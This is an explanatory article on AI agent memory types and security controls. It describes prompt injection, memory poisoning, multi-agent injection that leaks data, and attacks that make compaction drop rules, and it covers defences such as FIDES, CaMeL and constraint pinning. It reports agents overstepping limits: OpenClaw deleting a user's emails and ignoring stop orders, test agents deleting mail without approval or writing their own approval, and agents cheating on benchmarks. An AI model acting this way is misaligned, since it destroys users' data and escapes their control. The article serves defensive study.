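# The four types of AI agent memory (working, episodic, semantic, procedural) and the control each needs

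## The four types of agent memory and the four controls

Agent memory is the information that an AI agent keeps during a task and from one task to the next. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. Researchers commonly sort agent memory into four types, using names from psychology. Working memory holds information for the current task. Episodic memory holds records of particular past cases, semantic memory holds claims about the world, a user or an organisation, and procedural memory holds ways of acting, such as scripts and standing instructions. Each type fails in its own way, so each needs its own rules for recording where an item came from (provenance), limiting who may use it (isolation), tracing and reversing changes to it (versioning) and removing it (disposal).

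### What happens between two calls

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe such models as "stateless" in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. In each call, a program sends the model some text and the model returns a continuation. The software stores intermediate results during the call to avoid recomputing them for every new word, but it normally discards them when the request ends (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*). The call doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training. A chatbot can refer to an earlier message only because the program sends the conversation again each time, with the newest message at the end.

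That works until the conversation outgrows the context window, the text a model can read in one call, or until the user closes the session and comes back next week. The program then has to save text outside the model, in a file or database. Later it selects some of that text and places it in the context window, a step engineers call retrieval. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical debugging assistant with no such store. Every Monday it rereads the same project notes and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

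Longer context windows have eased the problem without removing it. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on what happened in earlier sessions. An agent that actively managed a memory store completed over 80% of the tasks, while a baseline with only a long context completed roughly 45%. The gap is probably smaller in everyday use, where not every task depends on earlier sessions.

### One cycle of an agent

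Take an invented example: a shop whose support agent handles returns. The live chat with a customer is the agent's working memory. The shop's past tickets, each a record of what a customer asked and what the agent did, are its episodic memory. The returns policy, which requires a receipt for every refund, is semantic memory. The refund script, a short program that checks the order and pays the money back, is procedural memory. (Du also uses a returns desk to show how the four types fit together; this shop and its details are fictional.)

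Suppose a customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The agent observes the message when the program adds it to the context window. The program then searches the stores, retrieves the relevant paragraph of the policy and an earlier ticket from the same customer, and places both beside the message. The model reasons over this text and proposes asking for the receipt. The program acts by sending that question to the customer, then writes the exchange to the ticket. When the customer uploads a receipt, the cycle runs again, and this time the model proposes running the refund script.

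Real systems use more elaborate versions of these steps. Sumers and colleagues divide the reasoning into proposing candidate actions, evaluating them and selecting one, although they observe that many early agents generated a single action and took it. They also treat writing to long-term memory as an action the agent can choose, just like an action in the outside world.

Du puts the cycle into two equations:

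aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, Mₜ is the whole memory at that step, and R is the retrieval function that selects part of the memory to suit the input. The model π takes the input, the retrieved part and the current goals gₜ, and produces the action aₜ. The function U then builds the next memory state from the current one, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ.

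This has two consequences for controlling such a system. In the first equation, stored text affects an action only if R selects it, so an item can sit in the store for months without effect and then matter a great deal. In the second equation, the input xₜ goes directly into the update, so a stranger's words can enter the memory in the same step in which the agent answers them. Du adds that in a well-designed system U not only appends new text but also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

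Systems differ in what controls writes to memory. Some follow fixed rules, such as writing a summary after a set number of turns. Others give the model memory commands as tools and let it choose when to use them; MemGPT is the best-known early example. More recent work uses reinforcement learning to train models to store, update and discard items. When the model has this choice, the same model that processes a customer's message also determines whether the message is stored as a memory.

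### Where the four types come from

The oldest of the distinctions is between episodic and semantic memory, which the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed in a 1972 book chapter. In a 1987 retrospective, he traced it to a conference he had helped organise in Pittsburgh in March 1971. Three papers there were about how people understand language, and all three used the new term "semantic memory", which came from a 1966 dissertation by M. Ross Quillian. Tulving concluded that the speakers were not discussing the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments of 1885, and he wondered what to call the older kind. "Event memory" already had another use, so he settled on "episodic" after finding the word "nonepisodic" in a book by the philosopher Stanley Munsat.

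Tulving defined episodic memory as memory for personal events and their relations in time and space, and semantic memory as organised knowledge of words, their meanings and the relations among them. He also included rules and algorithms for manipulating symbols in semantic memory, though most of those would now count as procedural memory in a software agent. He called the distinction "not at all original", since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had long expressed similar ideas.

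Working memory has a separate history. In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model in which a central executive directs a few buffers of limited capacity. Du maps the language model onto the executive and the context window onto the buffers.

Evidence for a procedural type of memory came from a patient known as H.M., whose brain surgery for epilepsy left him unable to remember new events for long. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. His tracing improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before. Many psychologists read this as proof that skills are separate from knowledge of facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, a later critique, argues that H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them, so his performance did depend on facts. Similarly, a refund script that runs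 without errors will still issue wrong refunds if it relies on the wrong policy.

Computer scientists turned these categories into separate components of a cognitive architecture, the fixed structure within which an agent's knowledge operates, whatever the task. Most such architectures grew out of production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used a thermostat as an example: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.

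Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a working memory for the current situation and three long-term stores: procedural memory for procedures, semantic memory for facts the agent "knows", and episodic memory for experiences it "remembers". In his example, an agent is asked to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down so that it becomes MOM, and then say when it last saw that person's sister. The agent looks up the mother's sister in semantic memory and the latest meeting with her in episodic memory, while rules in procedural memory parse the instructions and start each lookup.

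The stores also fill in different ways, which affects how to control them. Soar automatically saves an episode at the end of every decision, but a fact enters semantic memory only if the agent deliberately stores it. When the agent reasons its way out of an impasse, a process called chunking automatically condenses that reasoning into a new rule.

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, does not separate episodic from semantic memory. It has procedural memory and a single declarative store for both facts and experiences. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, considers this the least fundamental of the main differences between the two architectures, although he grants that reasoning about past experiences is much harder in ACT-R. The split is therefore a choice designers make because it is useful. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016)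 describes dividing long-term memory into procedural, semantic and episodic parts as typical of the field.

### The definitions in CoALA

Symbolic architectures lost ground because they needed many hand-written rules and a world that logical formulas could describe, whereas language models need neither. Sumers and colleagues noticed that a language model resembles a production system in that it turns a text X into X followed by a continuation Y, with a probability for each possible Y. If so, the structures that once organised rules could organise language models too. Their 2023 framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), applied the four types of memory to language agents, and its definitions are now a common reference point.

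In CoALA, working memory holds the active information for the current decision cycle, including recent inputs, retrieved knowledge, intermediate conclusions and goals. Sumers and colleagues treat it as a data structure that persists across model calls. The program builds each prompt from part of it and parses the model's output back into it. Working memory is slightly broader than the context window, since a variable can hold an order number that never appears in a prompt, but most of what matters in it passes through the window.

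Episodic memory stores experience from earlier decision cycles, for instance logs of events or the moves of past games. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. Its contents may be a fixed reference work that the agent only reads, or conclusions that the agent has drawn and saved. Reflexion, a system from 2023, had a model review its failed attempts and keep notes such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for the next try. (Sumers and colleagues count these notes as semantic, while Du lists them as episodic.)

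Procedural memory includes the model's weights, which implicitly encode how to continue a text, write code or hold a conversation, and the agent's code, which is explicit and includes its prompt templates. Some of that code carries out particular actions, such as retrieval or a refund, and some runs the decision cycle. Unlike episodic and semantic memory, procedural memory can't start out empty, because without initial code from a designer there is no agent to do the learning.

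The explicit form is much easier to control than the model's weights. A person can read a script, compare it with last month's version and restore the old one, but nobody can do that with billions of numerical parameters. Huang and colleagues also warn that changing weights to add new knowledge may distort what the model had already learned. Sumers and colleagues judge writing to either form of procedural memory to be significantly riskier than writing to the other long-term stores. The explicit form has nevertheless grown quickly since their paper appeared. Huang and colleagues describe an ecosystem of skills, which are bundles of instructions, code and other resources that an agent loads when needed and that people share between agents.

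Few agents use all four types equally. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of program snippets, which is a writable procedural memory. The Generative Agents, characters in a simulated town, record events in an episodic list and derive general statements from it for their semantic memory. ReAct, an early and simple design, has no long-term store beyond its weights and code. Nearly all other classifications include these four types, though some differ. Huang and colleagues, for example, add a fifth type for brief buffers of raw images and sound.

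During a chat with the invented shop about the leaking kettle, a customer falsely writes that "refunds need no receipt". The role that claim plays depends on which type of memory it is stored in.

| Type | What the shop keeps there | The false sentence, if it arrives there |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The live chat | A customer's message, word for word |
| Episodic memory | Past tickets | A record that a customer wrote, on a certain day, that refunds need no receipt |
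| Semantic memory | The returns policy | A rule that refunds need no receipt |
| Procedural memory | The refund script | A script without the step that checks for a receipt |

The episodic entry is true: a customer did write that, and an accurate ticket should include it. The semantic entry is false, and it no longer includes the words "a customer wrote", which would have warned a reader. In procedural memory, the claim may not appear at all, and its only trace may be a missing step. A check that compares each stored item with the facts would pass the episodic entry, could catch the semantic one, and would have nothing to compare in procedural memory.

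### Four questions about a stored item

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item, when, and from which earlier items. In the shop, it would distinguish a line that the returns manager approved from a line that a customer typed, even if the wording is identical.

The older architectures Soar and ACT-R offer a partial precedent. According to Laird, both track which rule or retrieval produced an element of working memory, though ACT-R does so less explicitly. Only the architecture maintains this metadata, and Laird describes a "wall" that keeps the agent's own reasoning from inspecting or altering it. A provenance record needs the same protection, because if the model can edit the record, an attacker can prompt it to do so. But Soar and ACT-R track derivations to learn new rules, not for security, and they keep no such record for elements that arrive through perception. A customer's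 message reaches a public-facing agent through perception, so the precedent doesn't cover the most important case.

Isolation limits which users, agents, tasks and tools may read, write or run a memory item. Security engineers call anyone or anything that holds such rights a principal, whether it is a customer, an employee, an agent or a background service. Sumers and colleagues sketch an isolation rule based on memory type, using a retail assistant as their example. The assistant may read and write episodic memory to record new interactions, but it may only read semantic and procedural memory, because it should not change the inventory or its own code. Under that rule, the false sentence could enter the shop's tickets but not its policy or its script.

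Setting permissions by memory type doesn't keep different customers' data separate. An agent with full access to the tickets can bring one customer's ticket into another customer's chat, so isolation also has to separate principals, such as customers, within a single store.

Versioning keeps earlier states of an item, or of a whole store, so that people can trace changes and reverse them. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. If the new text overwrites the old, an agent handling a dispute about last spring's order can't apply the terms that were in force then. And if someone discovers in June that a false rule entered the policy in April, the shop will want to know what the policy said in March.

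The last question, "when does this go, and does all of it go?", is about disposal, which means expiring, retiring or deleting an item together with its copies. The copies are the hard part, because a ticket may have been condensed into a weekly summary, and the summary into a general note about kettles. A derived item like this, meaning a memory built from other memories, can keep the ticket's content long after the ticket is gone. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues noted that research on language agents had mostly dealt with adding to memory, and that modifying and deleting were understudied. Du, writing in 2026, lists governance, which includes privacy and support for deletion requests, as one of five objectives for memory design. The objectives conflict, because a designer who wants the most useful memory is tempted to store everything, but someone may later have to find and erase any of the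 stored items.

The controls depend on each other, and most of all on provenance. A shop can delete everything it derived from a ticket only if it recorded the derivations, and it can choose which version to restore only if it knows when the bad item arrived.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the operator's instructions, the customer's message, a retrieved ticket and the contents of an attached file all reach the model as a single run of text in its context window. Developers mark the boundaries and train models to give the operator's text priority, but training doesn't guarantee that they will, and it sometimes fails. In the shop, an attacker might hide a line in an uploaded receipt that tells the agent to approve the refund. The attacker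 needs no password and no access to the shop's systems beyond the ability to send a file.

Memory poisoning means planting a false or harmful item in stored memory so that it affects later tasks. An attacker can do this through injection, using text that directs the model to save something, but an ordinary false claim can also work. For example, an agent that extracts useful facts from its chats may store "Refunds need no receipt" as a fact. A filter that looks only for commands would miss this claim because it contains no instruction.

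Du's two equations show why the damage from poisoning lasts. In a plain injection, the hostile text is part of the input xₜ and distorts the action aₜ. That can be serious if, for example, the agent pays a refund that can't be recovered. But the program discards the context when the chat closes, so the next customer gets an agent in its original state. If the update U has copied the text into the memory M, the text remains after the chat closes. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". The text returns to the context window whenever R selects it, possibly in front of a different customer and long after the attacker has left.

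Storing text can also make it seem more trustworthy. In the original chat, the sentence came from a customer who wanted a refund, which was some reason to doubt it. When the program later retrieves the sentence, it may appear under a heading such as "known facts" or "relevant policy", beside entries that deserve trust. The reason for doubt is lost unless the program stored the source and displays it with the sentence.

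The false rule can also lead to new records that support it. An agent that acts on the rule will pay refunds without receipts, and each refund leaves a ticket showing that the shop does so. These tickets accurately record real events. If the agent later retrieves them as examples, they support the false rule even after an employee has found and deleted the original entry.

Strictly speaking, poisoning requires someone to plant the item deliberately. But an honest customer who confuses this shop with another can leave the same sentence in memory, with the same effect on later refunds, so the controls have to work whatever the person's motive. They also have to trace a wrongful refund to a cause that entered memory in another conversation, perhaps weeks earlier. An employee who reads only the chat where the refund happened will find no attack there, because only a provenance record connects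 the two conversations.

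## Working memory: what the context window holds and what compaction removes

Most of an agent's working memory is text that a program reassembles before every model call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role: *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the person's request, *assistant* for the model's output and *tool* for whatever a tool returned. The list starts with the system and user messages. Then assistant messages requesting tool calls alternate with tool messages holding the results, until the model writes an answer instead of another request. For each model call, the program converts the whole list into one string and sends it with descriptions of the available tools.

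Retrieved memories have no role of their own in this scheme, so the developer has to put them inside one of the others. The choice matters because an old ticket pasted into the system message arrives with the developer's authority. In the invented shop, the context for the kettle complaint might look like this:

| Span of text | Role | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | System | The shop's developer |
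| Paragraph of the returns policy | Tool (search result) | The returns manager |
| Earlier ticket | Tool (search result) | The customer and the agent |
| Complaint about the kettle | User | The customer |
| Text of the uploaded receipt | Tool (file reader) | Unknown |

Three of these spans have the tool role, but a manager, a customer and an unknown person wrote them. The role shows how the text arrived, which is often a poor indication of who wrote it.

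### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instruction

Inside the string, the markers between messages are tokens (words or pieces of words) like any others. The model processes all of them through the same operation, attention, which Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, write as

Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of length d that form the rows of Q, K and V. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weights with the softmax function, and uses those weights to sum the values. The mask M excludes only tokens that come later in the text. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what that person is allowed to tell the model to do. However well a model has learnt to treat tool results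 as data, a sentence in a receipt still contributes to the next word the model writes.

Training alone has often failed to stop determined attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past twelve other probabilistic defences about as easily.

### Labels on each span

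If the model can't reliably keep track of who wrote what, the program around it can do so instead. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the labels over to the result whenever a program combines data. In working memory, each message, or each field of a tool's result, has a label that records its provenance. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES on this method.

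An integrity label marks a span as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the program derives new text from several spans, the result takes the stricter combination, written with the symbol ⊔:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Each set here contains the people permitted to read a piece of information. If the shop's agent drafts a reply from a customer's message and an internal note about suspected fraud, only people permitted to read both can receive the reply, which excludes the customer. Because a model call mixes everything in its context, FIDES by default gives the output the combined label of everything the model read.

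Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending money, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows a message only if every recipient has the right to read its contents. These checks run outside the model, so no wording in a receipt can override them.

If the method treats the whole context as untrusted after one untrusted message, the policy blocks every consequential action from then on, and the agent can do little. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to avoid this. A planning model reads only trusted text and chooses the actions. Untrusted text stays in variables, which the planner can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents. A quarantined model with no tools answers questions about what the variables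 contain.

CaMeL (2025) has the planner write a complete Python program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the tags record a value's sources and permitted readers, and CaMeL checks them at each tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. FIDES is less strict and hides a tool result only when the result's label is stricter than the current context's. The planner may open the variable that holds a hidden result, but doing so makes its context untrusted. It can also ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little to deliver an injected command, so a policy may let it influence an action.

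In the shop, the planner could ask whether the receipt shows the right order number. A forged receipt would still produce a false yes, and a single false yes could cost the shop the price of a kettle. Because its returns desk is public, the shop also has to deal with untrusted users. That problem is outside the scope of both systems, which are designed for a trusted user and an attacker somewhere in the data. FIDES allows other labels for user messages, so the shop could mark them untrusted, but then almost any refund that depends on what the customer wrote would need either a narrow yes-or-no channel or a human's approval.

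On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, FIDES stopped every attack when given suitable policies, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of them. Reports differ on how much such defences reduce task performance. *Open Challenges* calls CaMeL's performance comparable to that of an undefended agent, whereas Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% of task completion. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because it lets the undefended agent act freely when a careful company would make a person approve each consequential step. When they counted those approvals using OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent without labels needed 48.2 across the tasks it completed, an agent with basic labels 32.4 and FIDES 18.8. Their own design, Prudentia, gives the planner the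 labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It finished 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent without labels.

Labels mainly limit what an attacker's text can cause, and Kolluri and colleagues note that they don't prevent hallucinations or misread requests. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so someone watching which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about what it read.

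### Isolation by session and by subagent

A session is one continuous conversation or task with its own context. The contents of a context window don't carry over to later sessions automatically, however large the window is (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Giving each customer a separate session therefore keeps one customer's messages out of another's chat without relying on the model's judgement. It doesn't separate data in a ticket store or cache that the sessions share.

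A subagent is an agent that another agent calls as if it were a tool. It has its own context, which holds the parent's request and whatever the subagent reads, and it returns only a result. The parent can have a subagent go through 300 emails without adding them to its own context, and can give the subagent fewer tools.

The weak point is the handover between agents, where data can lose its untrusted label and become another agent's instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, which requires only the ability to write a record. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the database contents as untrusted and kept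 to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, and a CaMeL agent trusts whatever its user asks. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

The proposed remedy sends instructions and untrusted values through two channels, so the receiving planner never reads the values. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the risk on that benchmark, so the database case matters mainly because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. The two-channel design also completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest for the strongest models.

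### Compaction, step by step

Labels and isolation control what enters a context. On a long task, the history grows with every tool result, so the program also has to remove content. Compaction does this by replacing the history with a summary.

It begins when the history reaches a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

ℓ(H) ≥ α · L_max

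where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L_max is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the developer sets. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, α is typically between 0.90 and 0.95. Some developers compact far earlier to save money, at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, as Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, reports.

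The program then adds a request for a summary to the end of the history and sends everything to a model, usually the one already doing the task. Some programs first replace old tool results with a placeholder or remove the model's earlier reasoning. The summariser still reads the history as one undivided string, so a sentence planted in a tool result can influence the summary just as it can influence an action.

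Finally, the program opens a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some systems also carry over the last few messages word for word. The new context omits everything else, even if a log of it remains on disk.

When Wang and colleagues had several open models summarize histories of about 100,000 tokens, the summaries were only roughly 350 to 860 tokens long. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries of almost the same length. A longer history therefore leaves less room in the summary for each sentence, and the share of user instructions that survived fell as the history grew.

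Compaction also makes labels less precise. Under the default rule in FIDES, a summary takes the combined label of everything the summariser read. If the history held one untrusted email, the whole summary becomes untrusted, including the sentence that repeats the user's instruction. The instruction loses its authority if the designer accepts this label, but marking the summary as trusted would give the email some authority.

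### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". This instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

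The agent began moving mail to the trash in bulk. Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and killed the processes. By then, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

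The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain of it. She had earlier removed every line she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and later said she might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* accordingly describes what the agent "reportedly" did. Compaction also does not readily explain why the agent carried on after three orders to stop, all given after the deleting had begun.

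Wang and colleagues tested whether the explanation could be right. They built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions and told the model not to act until instructed. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted user then wrote something like "continue", which did not authorise any action. They saved 20 compacted states and resumed each one five times, with a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

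Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards, it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost it. The sessions came from only 20 summaries, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the direction is clear. A lost instruction doesn't always lead to harm, since the agent left the mail alone in the other 47 sessions without it.

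### How often rules disappear

Chen's *Governance Decay* measured the same effect across more models and more kinds of rules. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with ordinary work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. Code checks the agent's final tool call, so no one has to judge whether the agent broke the rule. Seven models each did nine tasks under seven conditions, with three repetitions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

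No model broke the rule while it was fully visible in the context window. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall and 59% for the two worst models. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the rule still had some effect on average after compaction. Most of the difference came from whether the summary kept the rule. For five models, Chen used a language model to judge this. Those agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions whose summaries kept it and in 38% of the 315 whose summaries dropped it. In the inbox experiment, the violation rate when the summary dropped the rule works out at 37%, which is close for such different set-ups.

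Compaction reduced compliance with arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a required region for software releases, by 50 percentage points. Compliance fell by only 6 points for rules against destroying a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number, because training has already taught the models to refuse such things. Compaction therefore weakens compliance most for the rules that a company most needs to state.

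Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. An agent running GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time after reading a summary written by GLM-5.1 and 53% of the time after reading one written by DeepSeek. Switching the agent to a more reliable model may therefore achieve little if an unreliable one still writes the summaries.

An attacker who controls something the agent reads can exploit this by adding text to the history that steers the summariser into leaving out a rule. A fixed version of the attack led to violations in 28% of cases across the seven models, no more than compaction alone caused. When Chen searched for the most effective wording for each of three models, the rate rose to between 65% and 100%. These figures come from a deliberately harsh test with a tight word limit for summaries. Summaries kept more rules when the limit was more generous.

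Wang and colleagues tested which instructions survive compaction. Their test suite, CONPACT, covers side constraints, which are user instructions that govern how to carry out a task and stay in force for later turns. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted them one at a time into 50 long histories from each of three settings (chat, tool use and research), giving 750 cases per setting for most compactors. They then compacted each history and had a language model judge whether the constraint was still there. A separate two-choice question tested whether a model would act on the constraint.

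The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. Methods that didn't use a language model to write the summary, such as keeping the five latest turns, preserved essentially none. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most, but its rate ranged from 98% in one setting to 6.7% in another. Constraints near the end of the history were preserved more often, as were those that the user repeated or marked as important, but repeating or marking a constraint didn't reliably preserve it. Instructions about process, such as always searching the web before answering, were preserved least often.

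CONPACT is somewhat artificial, since the researchers stitched many of the histories together from separate conversations. The constraint often had nothing to do with the surrounding text, so a summariser might reasonably treat it as irrelevant. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

### Why the scores hold up anyway

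Salle and colleagues studied how compaction affects agents' performance on three demanding benchmarks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs from scratch, and training small language models. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and at most about twice at the highest.

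The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. But on the research papers, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 under the most frequent compaction. The samples were small (three papers and two programs, with two runs of each configuration), and the results for training models were too noisy to support a conclusion.

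The same runs steadily lost rules. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before it, so later summaries cannot restore a rule once it has been omitted. Models again differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

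The study also covered 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people had given their agents 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, about six times the rate.

Compaction can remove an agent's rules without lowering its benchmark scores, partly because the agent can recover its work from disk. After losing its history, it can open the files of a half-built program and see what it was building. But the instruction to leave the login code alone exists only in the conversation, and nothing in the files would show that it was missing. The benchmarks also score the finished product, so an agent that ignores an instruction about method may score as well as one that follows it, or better, since cheating can be quicker.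 Salle and colleagues suggest that the summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a constraint, though not correctly.

They don't claim that losing the rules caused the cheating. In their runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat that rule in a summary.

The overall retention rate in real SWE-chat sessions was 81%, compared with 17% in CONPACT. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies counted. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints described the product itself, and summaries usually keep those, while CONPACT contains only side constraints. The models also differed, and CONPACT used mostly small open ones. Even if an agent keeps nearly two thirds of the instructions about what not to touch, a user would be unwise to rely on it keeping any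 particular one.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the rule out of the text that the summariser rewrites. In Chen's tests, compaction did not reduce compliance with a rule in the system message, because the program reloads that message unchanged. Compliance with the same rule fell by 50 points when the user had typed it into the conversation, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, protects rules from all of these sources. The program stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, and agents still carried out 99% of permitted requests.

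OpenClaw already had a place for such text, a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that its contents survive compaction and that Yue had given her instruction only in the chat. The agent promised to write the rule to memory afterwards. (Instruction files have their own risks, which belong with procedural memory.)

Reloading a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session the agent wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it, and in another it asked for confirmation while already deleting. Pinning also failed against a forged operator notice cancelling the pinned rules, if the notice was in the recent part of the context. Violations then rose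 to 17%, or 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. The model was again trying to infer authority from the text itself, which labels are meant to prevent.

Pinning works only if someone has identified the rule. To catch instructions given in passing, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the program attached after compaction. The list held between 90% and 95% of the constraints in the three settings. With it, models chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction, which is close to guessing because each question had two options. The small model had the most trouble with constraints on actions, the kind that protect an inbox, and caught 88% of them.

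Extraction also relies on users having the right to give standing orders. The extractor takes constraints only from the user's messages, so an instruction inside an email can't get onto the list directly. But at the returns desk the user is the customer, and "from now on, treat my refunds as approved" is the kind of sentence the extractor is built to pick up. Each entry on the list needs a label recording who it came from, and the program must check whether that person may set that kind of rule.

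A checkpoint brings versioning to working memory by saving a copy of the full context before compaction. Salle and colleagues had the agent save its whole history to a file and noted the file's location in the summary. Scores didn't improve, and for GPT-5.3-Codex on the research papers they fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Checkpoints are more useful to people, who can compare a summary with its source, find what is missing and resume from the earlier state. Wang and colleagues relied on checkpoints in their experiment, restarting from each saved state several times to compare the results. But a checkpoint restores only the context, so it can't reverse a refund or recall an email that has already gone out.

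The strongest protection against a dangerous action is a limit in the tool itself. In the inbox experiment, the deletion tool ran without any approval step, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard. Requiring a click from the user would have blocked the deletions, whatever the summary contained. GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, works roughly this way in one popular editor, where it reads freely but asks before other tool calls. The drawback is confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Labels can reduce the number of prompts, but they are meant to stop actions influenced by an attacker's text. A label policy would have stopped an agent that had read Yue's untrusted emails and then tried to delete them. It might have allowed an agent that kept the emails in hidden variables and decided by itself to delete everything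 older than a certain date, because no attacker's text had influenced that decision.

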